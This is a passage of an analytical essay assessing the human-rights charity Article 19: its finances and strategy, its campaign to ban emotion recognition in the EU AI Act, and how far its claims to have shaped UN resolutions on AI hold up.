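# Article 19's theory of change and track record in AI governance

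## What Article 19 is and how it expects to influence AI policy

Article 19 is an international charity that defends freedom of expression and the right to information. It was founded in 1987 and has its international office in London. It has long worked on censorship, press law and protest, and since the 2010s it has also covered internet infrastructure, surveillance and artificial intelligence. It has no authority over the companies and governments that make AI systems, so it tries to shape the rules they work under through research, legal analysis, coalitions, arguments to courts and participation in the bodies that write technical standards. Charities and their funders use the term "theory of change" for an account of how such activities lead to results.

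The organisation is named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media". Article 19's *Defending expression since 1987* lists the founders as the philanthropist J. Roderick MacArthur, Aryeh Neier of Human Rights Watch and Martin Ennals, a former head of Amnesty International. One of the organisation's first campaigns, in 1989, gathered more than 12,000 signatures in defence of the novelist Salman Rushdie.

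Article 19's AI work follows a pattern that goes back to the 1990s, in which the organisation helps to write a standard, wins UN backing for it, and can then quote it to governments as international opinion. In 1996 Article 19 and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg convened experts to write rules on when national security can justify limits on speech. The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert whom the UN's human-rights body appoints, endorsed the rules, known as the Johannesburg Principles, and courts later cited them. In 2012 Article 19 published a six-part test for deciding when speech amounts to incitement, and the test then appeared in the Rabat Plan of Action, the UN's guidance on the subject.

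### Offices, money and leadership

According to Article 19's *Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its London office houses the legal, policy and digital teams and supports regional offices in Bangladesh, Brazil, Canada, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Senegal, Tunisia and the United States. The Brazilian, Kenyan, Mexican and Dutch offices have their own boards and make their own management decisions. The group had an average of 169 employees in 2024, including 63 working on Latin America, ten on law and policy and eleven on global projects. The accounts don't report AI work separately, but probably few employees work full time on international AI rules.

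Article 19's income fell from £17.4m in 2023 to £15.0m in 2024, which the trustees attribute to a harder market for grants. Income had risen every year from 2020, when it was £11.8m, to 2023, according to *Financial history ARTICLE 19* from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. About £10.6m of the 2024 income was for particular projects. Article 19 could spend the other £4.4m as it chose, and the Swedish and Norwegian governments gave 57% of that.

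This Nordic money probably matters more to policy work than its size suggests. Lobbying over a UN resolution can take years, which makes it hard to fund with a project grant that has an end date. In 2024, unrestricted funds paid for more than half of the spending on law and policy, against less than a third of spending overall. The largest single donor, though, was the US State Department, which gave £3.5m for projects. Article 19 also lobbies some of its funders, including the European Commission, which drafted the EU's AI Act and gave it £632,000 that year. Nothing in the accounts suggests that donors set its positions, but accounts would be unlikely to show this.

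Article 19 had free reserves of £0.8m at the end of 2024, enough for less than three weeks of spending and below its target of £1.8m. In its *International Impact Report 2025*, the chair, Bob Latham, writes that foreign aid fell by almost a quarter that year and that the American cuts hit Article 19 itself. He adds that Sweden was one of two large donors that raised their aid budgets. The whole group's loss of income is harder to establish because Article 19's *Our funding* lists group accounts only up to 2024. Article 19's *Standard form publication requirement* (2026) reports that the Dutch foundation, which is taking over the European work from London, had income of €1.76m in 2025, up from €1.38m. The foundation has only six staff, so its income doesn't indicate how the rest of the group fared.

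Quinn McKew, executive director since 2020, has also left. Article 19's announcement, *Honouring Quinn McKew's service as she steps down*, is undated, but she joined in 2011 and left "after over 15 years", which suggests 2026. The accounts that the trustees approved in October 2025 still list her in the post. The board opened a search for a successor but did not name one at the time. Article 19 credits McKew with a large part in building its programme on digital infrastructure and human rights, so the vacancy directly affects its technology work.

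### From local to global and back

*About us* describes Article 19 as a "think–do organisation" that "propels" the movement for free expression. "Think" covers research and legal analysis, and "do" covers the work of the regional offices, such as training journalists. "Propel" is the vaguest of the three, but seems to mean spreading ideas through the wider movement by campaigns and advocacy.

The trustees call their method "local to global". Article 19 takes problems that people face in one country to international forums, then presses countries to apply the resulting international standards. An example from Thailand illustrates the first step, though it doesn't involve AI. Article 19 supported Duay Jai, a community group in the country's conflict-ridden south that monitors rights violations. When the UN Committee Against Torture reviewed Thailand in October 2024, Article 19 trained about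 70 leaders of small charities to use the review and helped Duay Jai and others speak to the committee in Geneva. Article 19 says the committee's recommendations reflected its calls to protect protesters from violence.

Article 19's Mexican office brought human-rights arguments into the national debate on AI legislation and worked with the justice authorities in the state of Nayarit on recommendations for using AI in criminal cases.

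### The three-part test

Human-rights law lets governments limit expression only if the limit passes what lawyers call the three-part test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that made much of the Universal Declaration binding, sets out this test in its own Article 19. A limit must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The legitimate aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Limits on peaceful assembly must meet similar conditions under the treaty.

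Suppose a police force wants to use live facial recognition at a march of 20,000 people. Cameras scan every face, and software compares each one with a watchlist. This is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement.

A general duty to prevent crime is a weak basis for meeting the first part of the test. Marchers need to be able to find out in advance when the police may scan them, who can be put on the watchlist and how long the police keep the images. If officers can decide all of this on the day, the scanning has no real legal basis, even if some statute exists.

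The second part depends on what the police are looking for. Catching people wanted for violent attacks falls under public order, but the scheme fails this part if its purpose is to record who turned up to oppose the government.

Even if the aim is good, the police still have to show that they need facial recognition when officers could look for a handful of named suspects in the ordinary way. They also have to weigh the benefit against the harm to everyone else. If the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand, officers would have about twenty innocent people to stop in a crowd of 20,000. A larger but less visible harm is that some people will stay at home because they don't want the state to know they were there.

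So the test can give different answers for different uses. A hunt for one armed attacker, under a detailed law and with a judge's approval, has a much better chance of passing than routine scanning. Yet in *Our strategy*, Article 19 commits itself to "demand a ban on biometrics", a blunter position. A ban requires the further argument that scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as a suspect and that no safeguard can make this proportionate. A police force can accept the test and reject that argument. The dispute matters because Article 19's human rights-based approach to AI means judging systems by existing treaties and banning those that cannot comply, and people who agree on the treaties can still disagree about which systems cannot comply.

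The test has support beyond Article 19. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies as well as rights groups, advises governments in its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* to ensure that restrictions on information meet the test.

### Four premises

Article 19 publishes no step-by-step theory of how it changes AI policy. The four premises below are a reconstruction from its strategy, *The Power of Our Voices*, which the trustees have extended to the end of 2026. (In its 2025 impact report the organisation mentions a new strategy that builds on this one. The Dutch foundation's 2026 form still gives the old one as its policy plan.)

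Article 19 starts from the idea that states have already accepted human-rights law as a standard, so an advocate only has to persuade a government to apply the values it signed up to, not to adopt new ones for AI. But accepting a general standard commits a state to few specific policies. Governments that want facial recognition will say that it is necessary and proportionate, and many will believe it. Article 19 reports that more than 70% of people have less freedom of expression than they had a decade ago, and most of them live in countries that had ratified the relevant treaties long before.

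Article 19 also tries to influence policy early. In its strategy, it promises to build up empirical research "to shape international standards", and it takes pride in having raised human rights early in debates on internet infrastructure. Research that arrives before a technology spreads can set the terms of debate while few agencies have bought the product and few companies depend on selling it. The campaign on emotion recognition, software sold as able to read feelings from faces or voices, relies on this approach. But early on there is little harm to point to, so lawmakers can dismiss the research as speculation. By the time the evidence is good, the technology has customers. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, and acting early solves only the problem of established customers.

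The third premise is that coalitions and expert access get wording into official texts. Article 19 describes "building bridges" between communities, governments, companies and standards bodies as its "unique contribution". The premise seems plausible, since officials who draft rules on unfamiliar technology need help. But they choose whose help to take, and they may pick the wording that suits them or requires the least of them. Coalitions also need money, and Article 19's grants to partner organisations fell by half in 2024, from £3.4m to £1.7m.

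The approach works only if those texts change what governments and companies do. This is its weakest step, and Article 19's record on other subjects shows how slow it can be. The regulations needed to put Kenya's access to information law into operation came into force only in 2024, after what Article 19 describes as an eight-year campaign. UN resolutions have no legal force, and even a binding AI law can still leave exceptions for the police and security services, the users Article 19 worries about most.

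This is very different from the public account of change in Article 19's strategy, where a few quiet voices grow into "a demand too deafening to ignore", as in #MeToo and the school climate strikes. The AI work depends far more on lawyers and researchers meeting officials than on crowds. That pressure is harder to see than a mass protest because a conversation with someone drafting a policy often leaves no visible evidence.

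### What counts as a result

Article 19's work can produce results at four levels: officials consult it (access), its wording gets into an official document (text), that wording has legal force (binding rule), and governments or companies change their behaviour (practice). Each level is harder to reach than the one before, and success at one does not guarantee the next. The following examples are Article 19's own accounts, taken from its trustees' report for 2024.

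| What Article 19 reports for 2024 | Level |
|---|---|
| It trained nearly 5,000 journalists, activists and human-rights defenders | Activity, below all four levels |
| It gained a permanent seat on the Mexican Senate's working group on AI | Access |
| Iraqi MPs revised a bill on access to information, amending about 70% of its provisions | Text |
| Kenya's regulations on access to information came into force | Binding rule |
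| Poland's justice ministry withdrew 37 lawsuits meant to silence critics | Practice |

The trustees present the training as one of three "high-level impacts" of the year. It may well have helped people, but the figure counts only those who took part, not how many later published something or stayed out of prison. The Senate seat is a better sign of influence on AI policy because it gives Article 19 a regular chance to comment on proposals, though it doesn't show whether any senator changed a proposal in response.

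The level of a result also doesn't show who caused it. Attribution is the claim that the result would not have happened without the organisation, while contribution is the weaker claim that the organisation was one of several causes. In Poland, Article 19 pressed the new government to act on abusive lawsuits and co-organised a conference in April 2024 where the justice minister promised reform. But the previous government had started the 37 lawsuits, and the new one had its own reasons to drop them, so only the claim of contribution is believable. The case for Article 19's influence would be stronger with a dated proposal from the organisation, wording that entered a draft only after Article 19 proposed it, or an official who said where an idea came from.

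Article 19 is touchy about whether change would have happened without its work. Its strategy counts the claim that "change would've happened anyway" among the tactics people use to silence activists. People surely do use it that way sometimes, but any donor also has to ask the question before deciding where the next grant should go.

The trustees cite an outside evaluation of an internet-freedom project in Asia and the Pacific, but the findings they report are about inclusion and don't show whether any government changed its rules. For example, staff kept a database of partners by gender to help them find diverse speakers.

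Article 19 has slightly changed how it describes its role in policy changes. For 2024, the trustees listed their main achievements "as a direct result" of its work, including the claim that all 193 UN member states had adopted its position on AI. For 2025, Article 19 counts 16 laws, resolutions and policies adopted "in line with our positions", which means only that they agree with those positions, though the heading above reads "Thanks to our work in 2025". The total also combines binding laws with resolutions, which are generally non-binding, so it mixes two of the four levels. Article 19 gives no matching figure for measures that went against its positions that year, when by its own account free expression was at its weakest in 60 years.

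## Emotion recognition and the EU AI Act

The campaign against emotion recognition is the best test of Article 19's belief in early research, because Article 19 published its evidence three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, bans some uses and places duties on others it classes as high-risk. Article 19 wanted it to ban emotion recognition everywhere. The Act bans it in workplaces and education, with exceptions, but allows police forces and border agencies to use it.

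### A study of the Chinese market

The evidence is in Article 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study by Vidushi Marda, who worked for the organisation, and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. They searched two Chinese academic databases and a company directory that listed 19 firms as working on emotion recognition. Eight of those firms sold products for public security, driving or education, the uses they had chosen to study. They found 19 more companies through articles that mentioned the eight, for a total of 27.

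Marda and Ahmed favoured companies with credible sources and named customers, so their sample is good for showing what the products do but poor for estimating how common they are. They drew much of their material from marketing and local news, and they concede that some of the firms may have closed.

Ten of the companies sold to police and other security agencies, which wanted to pick suspicious people out of a crowd or read suspects' faces during questioning. According to a local news story, one firm, Alpha Hawkeye, helped catch 153 "criminals" at a railway station in a year. The offence given in the headline was having two identity cards. Another company, EmoKit, promoted its interrogation software to police by pointing out that stronger protections for suspects had made cases harder to solve.

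The material on schools is more detailed. At Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, the camera maker Hikvision installed a system that graded students A, B or C on their expressions and behaviour and alerted the teacher to anyone inattentive. One student said she no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. Others stopped taking the system seriously after noticing that it marked attentive classmates as unfocused. The school said in spring 2019 that it had stopped assessing facial expressions, though its cameras still detected heads resting on desks. At another school, students unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

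In transport, the products ranged from trivial to worrying. A reporter testing a Great Wall Motors car found that it played livelier music when it classified the reporter as angry. The insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that predicted risk from drivers' expressions, and researchers at a highway institute proposed scanning faces at toll booths to identify people about to evade the toll.

### The case for a total ban

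Article 19 asked governments to ban the "conception, design, development, deployment, sale, import and export" of emotion recognition. It argued that the science is unsound, that the technology would violate rights even if it became more accurate, and that a ban has to come before the technology spreads.

Most face-reading products depend on Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that people everywhere show the same few emotions with the same expressions, and that fleeting "micro-expressions" reveal feelings they are trying to hide. The theory grew out of the psychologist Paul Ekman's work in the 1960s. Marda and Ahmed cite a 2019 review of about 1,000 papers, in which Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists concluded that scientists know too little about how faces express emotion to base important decisions on facial expressions. They also cite Lauren Rhue's test of two products on photographs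 of basketball players. Face++, a Chinese product, rated Black players' faces as twice as angry as white players', and a Microsoft product rated them as three times as angry.

Vendors answer that they no longer rely on expressions alone. One developer told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that its software now detects muscle tremors, heart rate and blood pressure, which people cannot control. But a racing heart doesn't show whether a traveller is smuggling something or is just afraid of missing a flight. Accuracy figures are limited evidence too. Police officers helped one company, Xinktech, label more than 2,000 hours of video, and software trained that way may only learn to reproduce the officers' judgements.

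Some of the campaign's claims go beyond this evidence. Marda and Jakubowska, in a joint article for Article 19 and the digital-rights network EDRi, write that these systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do". The 2019 review supports the narrower claim that nobody can do it reliably now. Access Now, another digital-rights group, took a more careful position in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It wanted a blanket ban but would allow exceptions later if someone proved that a system worked and did not undermine rights.

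The argument from rights matters more, because it would still apply if the software worked better. People who know that a camera is monitoring their mood will fake the expected one, and freedom of expression includes the freedom to express nothing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects suspects from having to testify against themselves. That protection is weaker if a software reading of a silent suspect's face can count as testimony.

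These arguments are persuasive for interrogations and classrooms, where people cannot walk away, but much less so for a patient who chooses to use the technology. Affectiva, an early company in the field, says it began with a device like Google Glass that helped autistic people read others' expressions. *Emotional Entanglement* leaves medical uses out of its detailed analysis, yet the ban it proposes would cover them. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also called for a ban in June 2021, but suggested exceptions for health and research. Access Now objected that patients need protection from a product that doesn't work. That is a good reason not to use it on them today, but because the objection rests on bad science, it gives no reason to forbid an accurate tool that a patient wants.

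Safety is the other hard case. When the Guardian put the criticisms to Taigusys, which sells to prisons and schools, the company argued that the technology could prevent violence (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2021). AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera* describes monitoring drivers for distress as one of the benign uses that Ahmed found. Marda and Jakubowska answer part of this by distinguishing software that infers feelings from devices that measure a bodily state, such as heart-rate monitors. On that view, an alarm for drowsy drivers could be allowed, but not one for angry drivers. Article 19's concern about the latter is that companies will reuse the data they collect, as Ping An seemed to plan when it moved from preventing accidents towards assessing insurance. A ban would stop that, but a strict rule against reuse might too.

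Article 19's thinking on timing drew on facial recognition, which campaigners had opposed in force only once it was everywhere. Marda told another reporter, whose article also ran in the Taipei Times (2021), that a city full of cameras can add emotion recognition cheaply. Yet the study found that none of the 27 companies seemed to have immediate plans to export, so European lawmakers could fairly ask what harm they were meant to prevent. The best European example was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial in Hungary, Latvia and Greece that used cameras to look for signs of deception in travellers' faces. Doubt of this kind supports a moratorium, which halts a technology while people gather evidence, at least as well as a permanent ban.

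Article 19 has since moved some way towards that view. In a 2024 report on AI "red lines", a campaigners' term for outright bans, it advises groups to consider calling for a moratorium where calling for a ban would end the discussion. It also warns them against making a technology's inaccuracy their main argument. The report admits that official secrecy makes it "nearly impossible to secure bans before deployment", which is a problem for Article 19's strategy of intervening early.

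### From the proposal to Article 5

The Commission's April 2021 proposal reflected almost nothing of the study. It classed most emotion recognition as limited-risk, so operators only had to tell people they were using it. Police and border uses counted as high-risk. Article 19 replied that a notice would do nothing about the danger, and asked for a ban that covered all users. For example, telling a student that a camera is grading her attention doesn't allow her to avoid it.

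Article 19 also objected to the proposal's rules on remote biometric identification. The Commission wanted to ban only live identification by police in public places, with broad exceptions. Article 19 wanted the ban to cover private users and "post" identification, in which software searches recordings afterwards. It makes little difference to a protester whether the police identify them the same day or a week later.

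Coalitions did much of the lobbying that followed, and Article 19 did not lead all of it. In November 2021, 123 organisations called for a ban on emotion recognition in a joint statement. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* attributes the statement to nine drafting groups, which did not include Article 19. Access Now, EDRi and the European Disability Forum then led the drafting of an amendment for the ban, which had a limited exemption for assistive technology, according to EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 19 did help write a companion paper, Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Acts treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022), on software that sorts people into groups by their physical features.

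Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022) complained that the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022 still contained no ban on emotion recognition. A year later Article 19 helped draft a new appeal to MEPs, Amnesty International's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023). Two committees then backed a ban on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act* (2023), and the full Parliament adopted that position in June 2023.

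Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, which represents national governments. As the talks continued in December, Article 19 and 59 other organisations warned that governments were trying to keep emotion recognition for policing and migration. The governments kept those uses out of the final ban. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The Act classifies other emotion recognition as high-risk, which makes it legal under conditions.

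| Issue | What Article 19 asked for | What Parliament backed in 2023 | What became law in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Ban | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotion recognition by police and border agencies | Ban | Ban | Legal as high-risk |
| Emotion recognition elsewhere, such as in shops | Ban | Legal as high-risk | Legal as high-risk |
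| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for all users | Ban for all users | Ban for police only, with exceptions for finding victims, stopping imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
| Biometric identification from recordings | Ban | Ban, except for police investigating serious crimes with a court's approval | Legal as high-risk, with extra conditions for police |
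| Export of emotion recognition | Ban | Ban on exporting the kinds of system that Article 5 prohibits | No ban |

Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The same day, Article 19 said the Act "fails to ban harmful biometric technologies". It welcomed the bans on social scoring and predictive policing, but maintained that no use of emotion recognition is compatible with human rights. It also criticised the exceptions for live identification and the Act's heavy reliance on technical standards.

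The criticism is strongest on policing. The Act's preamble justifies the ban at work and in education partly by the imbalance of power there. A suspect under interrogation has even less power than an office worker and far more to lose, so the same reasoning should protect suspects first. Governments probably left policing out of the ban because they wanted their own agencies to be able to use emotion recognition.

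In its report on red lines, though, Article 19 judges the result too harshly. It cites the Act as a case where even "the most robust, coordinated and mature civil society advocacy" failed to produce a red line. A ban on reading the emotions of employees and students is a red line, even with exceptions. It is also binding, and it covers classrooms, the setting *Emotional Entanglement* had described in most detail.

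### How much was Article 19's doing

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called on regulators in December 2019 to ban emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives, before Article 19 called for a ban. Article 19 published its call before the Commission proposed the Act, but this didn't help much at first, since the Commission still settled on a notice requirement.

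The study reached Article 19's allies. Access Now's submission of August 2021 names Article 19 among the groups that had long pointed out the dangers. It lists the rights at risk as privacy, freedom of expression, protest, the right against self-incrimination, and equality and non-discrimination. *Emotional Entanglement* has a section on each, in the same order. Access Now later helped lead the drafting of the coalition's amendment, so the study could plausibly have influenced the text that MEPs had in front of them.

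The Act's wording leads back to a 2019 review by Barrett and her colleagues. The preamble gives the main shortcomings of emotion recognition as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that the review identified. Article 19 and Access Now both cited the review, but an official could just as easily have found it without them.

MEPs who wanted a ban could also point to the EU's own data-protection bodies, which carry more weight in Brussels than a London charity. Without Article 19, the letter of December 2023 would still have had the backing of 59 organisations. The coalition may well have made a difference, given how far Parliament moved between April 2022 and June 2023. Article 19 contributed some of the most detailed evidence of how the products work in practice, but the ban would probably have looked much the same without it.

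### The law since 2024

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines in which it interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring at work, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. The ban protects job applicants as well as staff, but not customers. A call centre may therefore analyse callers' voices for emotion, subject to other law, but not its agents' voices. Software that infers feelings from written text alone is also outside the ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data.

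Access Now had warned of a worse gap in the 2021 proposal, which counted data as biometric only if it could identify a particular person and so might not have covered systems that rely on heart rate or gait. The final Act dropped the identification requirement.

National authorities enforce the ban, and since August 2025 the maximum fine has been €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch data-protection authority started early, asking for views on the ban in October 2024. EPIC, an American privacy group, responded with *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024). Decisions against employers and vendors, and ultimately the courts, will have to settle how far the medical and safety exceptions extend, because the guidelines cannot.

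The rules that matter for police and border agencies are the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in late 2025, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, companies can sell emotion recognition to police without meeting the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, though data-protection law still applies.

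Article 19 was one of 41 organisations behind EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), which asked EU institutions in April to reject the omnibus because it weakened safeguards and the Commission had not assessed its impact. After Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, Article 19 joined Amnesty International and several other groups in asking them again to reject it. The omnibus became law in July.

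The campaigners did save part of one safeguard. A company can escape the high-risk duties by deciding that its system poses no significant risk, but it has to record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, credits civil society with stopping this. The April letter can't have done so, because its signatories welcomed that Parliament and the Council had already restored the requirement. They wanted it restored in full, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) notes that companies will have to disclose less than before. This may matter little for emotion recognition, since the Act denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people, and most emotion recognition probably does.

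Lawmakers also used the omnibus to add bans to Article 5, but left its ban on emotion recognition unchanged. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and gives 2 December 2026 as their start date.

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the omnibus kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so operators of permitted emotion recognition must now tell people about it. This duty does not apply to systems that police may legally use to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

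## United Nations resolutions and reports on AI

Article 19's largest claim about AI is that its work led all 193 UN member states to adopt its position in 2024. Its trustees base this claim on a General Assembly resolution from March 2024 and on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy from that September. Both texts contain wording that Article 19 wanted, but states had accepted most of that wording before 2024, and the most important sentence came from a report by the UN's own human-rights office.

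### How a charity gets its words into a UN text

Only states can vote on and adopt resolutions. One government or a small group drafts each resolution and leads the negotiations, so a charity has to persuade those governments. Article 19 says it sent written comments on a 2025 Human Rights Council resolution, met delegations and took part in negotiations.

The written comments rely on "agreed language", meaning wording that states have already accepted in earlier resolutions. When states were preparing the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that they adopted in September 2024, Article 19 sent them proposals built largely from such wording and printed the source under each one. For example, it asked that states and companies check AI systems for human-rights harm throughout the systems' life cycle, and quoted a Human Rights Council resolution that encouraged almost exactly that. Diplomats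 like familiar sentences because they can usually accept them without asking their ministry for new instructions, and a government that has agreed to a sentence once will find it awkward to refuse it later.

This makes Article 19's influence hard to measure. The better the technique works, the more the final text resembles earlier statements by states, and the harder it is to trace to Article 19. The technique also works badly for new demands. States have never agreed to ban emotion recognition, for example, so Article 19 has no earlier sentence to copy.

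Charities also publish joint statements, which show diplomats that a demand has wide support but hide which group did the work.

UN resolutions on AI do not bind states, so nobody can sue a police force for breaching one, and the UN cannot fine a government that ignores one. A resolution can require work from the UN's own staff. The 2025 resolution required the High Commissioner for Human Rights to hold regional workshops and write a report. Resolutions also provide agreed language for later texts, and campaigners can quote them to governments that accepted them. Quoting them works on governments that mind looking inconsistent, but those are rarely the governments Article 19 worries about most.

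The General Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote. This means only that no state asked for one, so it is weak evidence that all 193 governments support every paragraph.

### The clause behind the 193-states claim

The trustees' claim depends mainly on one clause of the March 2024 resolution. The clause calls on states and others not to use an AI system if it is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or if it puts people's rights at undue risk. This position is very close to Article 19's human rights-based approach.

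Two and a half years earlier, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had already recommended, in the report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), that states "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human-rights law. For other high-risk systems, the report recommended halting sale and use until adequate safeguards existed.

The report's footnotes credit submissions from many charities, including four that later joined Article 19 in a statement on the March 2024 resolution, but not from Article 19 itself. The report says emotion recognition "lacks a solid scientific basis" and cites the 2019 review by Barrett and other psychologists that Article 19 had also used. It doesn't cite *Emotional Entanglement*, which had come out eight months before. Officials may have read that study without citing it, but nothing in the report suggests that the clause began with Article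 19.

The best outside evidence for Article 19's role comes from July 2023, when the Human Rights Council renewed a resolution on new technologies. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a digital-rights group, followed the talks. According to GPD's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), it and Article 19 were among the groups that asked for a recommendation to halt or ban AI that cannot comply with human-rights law, as the 2021 report had proposed. The Council did not adopt the recommendation and only acknowledged that some applications "present an unacceptable risk to human rights". The Association for Progressive Communications had also pressed the Council for a ban on technologies that cannot meet human-rights obligations.

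Five months later, the General Assembly accepted a version of the High Commissioner's proposal. Its resolution, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI applications that cannot be operated lawfully or that pose undue risks to human rights, "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place. The drafting is a little muddled, because no safeguard can fix a system that is impossible to operate lawfully. The High Commissioner had proposed banning those systems and suspending only the risky ones. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN General Assembly adopts the first resolution on human rights* (2023), describes the resolution as a Czech initiative, submitted with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and others.

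The United States led the March 2024 resolution. Its representative introduced the text and told the Assembly that her country had engaged with over 120 others on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The negotiations took nearly four months, according to Alper's (2024) Reuters report, *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence*. They must therefore have begun around the time states were finishing the Czech text. The American version repeats the clause almost word for word, but it replaces "applications" with "systems", adds a mention of people in vulnerable situations, and drops the condition about safeguards.

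| Date | Text | AI that cannot comply with human-rights law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | High Commissioner's report | States should ban it |
| July 2023 | Human Rights Council resolution | Some AI poses an unacceptable risk, but no call to stop using it |
| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution led by Czechia | States and others should not use it until safeguards exist |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution led by the US | States and others should not use it, but the text covers only non-military AI |
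| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No equivalent clause |

Article 19's first public response to the March resolution was much more modest than the trustees' claim. In a joint statement, *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, it and eight other groups "strongly commend" the clause but do not say they put it there. They call the process a "solo approach" and complain that the United States took the text straight to the full Assembly, bypassing the usual committees, where states negotiate together. This criticism suggests that Article 19 did not get its position adopted. The groups also object that the resolution leaves out military AI, says too little about human rights in its plans for development, and hedges its promise of inclusive participation.

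The statement also asks states to ban particular technologies, including emotion recognition. The clause names no technology and leaves each government to decide which systems are impossible to operate lawfully, which is the main weakness of the claim. China and EU governments could therefore support the resolution without changing anything. China co-sponsored it although Chinese companies were selling emotion recognition to police and schools, and EU governments joined the consensus eight days after the European Parliament approved an AI Act that lets police use the technology. The clause also covers only the use of AI, whereas Article 19 wanted to stop the sale and export of emotion recognition too.

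All 193 states therefore accepted only the general principle, the part of Article 19's position that constrains governments least. Article 19 can fairly claim to have contributed, but the December 2023 resolution would support that claim better than the one its trustees chose. Article 19 asked for the clause that July, and states first refused it, then accepted it. Its UN representative seems to agree. In *Global Digital Compact Townhall meeting*, Anna Oosterlinck (2025) traces the commitment to the December resolution and doesn't mention the American one. Even so, the sequence doesn't show who persuaded the Czech diplomats, who could draw on the High Commissioner's report and would have heard the same request from several groups.

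### The Global Digital Compact

The trustees credit Article 19's advocacy with securing the Compact's objective on protecting human rights and its call for companies to carry out human-rights due diligence on digital technologies throughout their life cycle. Due diligence means looking for harm a product may do to people's rights and then preventing it.

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, so it is fair to compare it with Article 19's proposals for the Pact. Article 19 asked for due diligence by "states and companies", but the passage that the trustees celebrate addresses only companies. Omitting states is a real loss, since police forces and border agencies buy many of the systems that Article 19 most objects to. Due diligence by companies was hardly a new idea. It was included in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council unanimously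 endorsed in 2011, and the December 2023 resolution had already applied it to AI, for states as well as companies.

It is also hard to imagine a UN agreement on digital policy without a human rights objective. But some governments try to weaken such language, and Article 19 may have helped defend it. Defensive work deserves credit, but it is hard to detect in a final text, and the trustees present the result as a gain.

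The joint statement had urged states to "take heed of this consensus call" when they negotiated the Compact, but the Compact did not include the clause that Article 19 had praised in March. States instead agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and hold regular intergovernmental discussions of how to govern it. The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, but Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and Russia tried to amend it at the last moment, so the support of all 193 states was less solid than the trustees imply.

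### Biometrics at the Human Rights Council

Article 19 has better evidence of progress on biometric surveillance. In April 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted a Norway-led resolution on human-rights defenders and new technologies, co-sponsored by more than 50 countries. According to Article 19, it was the first UN resolution to call on governments to ensure that neither public nor private actors use facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance. Under the resolution, other uses must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

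This commitment names a technology and a use, so a government can't accept it quite as easily as the 2024 clause. It still falls short of the complete ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces that Article 19 has long wanted. Article 19 tells states that to honour the commitment they must "immediately ban" all indiscriminate use of biometrics in public. A police force will reply that its use is targeted because it searches only for people on a watchlist. The commitment's reach depends largely on what counts as "mass surveillance", which the two sides will continue to dispute.

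Article 19 is also more candid about this resolution than about the Compact. It reports that after pressure from some delegations, negotiators removed an explicit reference to transnational repression (governments pursuing their critics abroad). They also cut specific measures against abusive lawsuits. These cuts show what Article 19 wanted and failed to get, even from a friendly government's draft.

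### Special Rapporteurs

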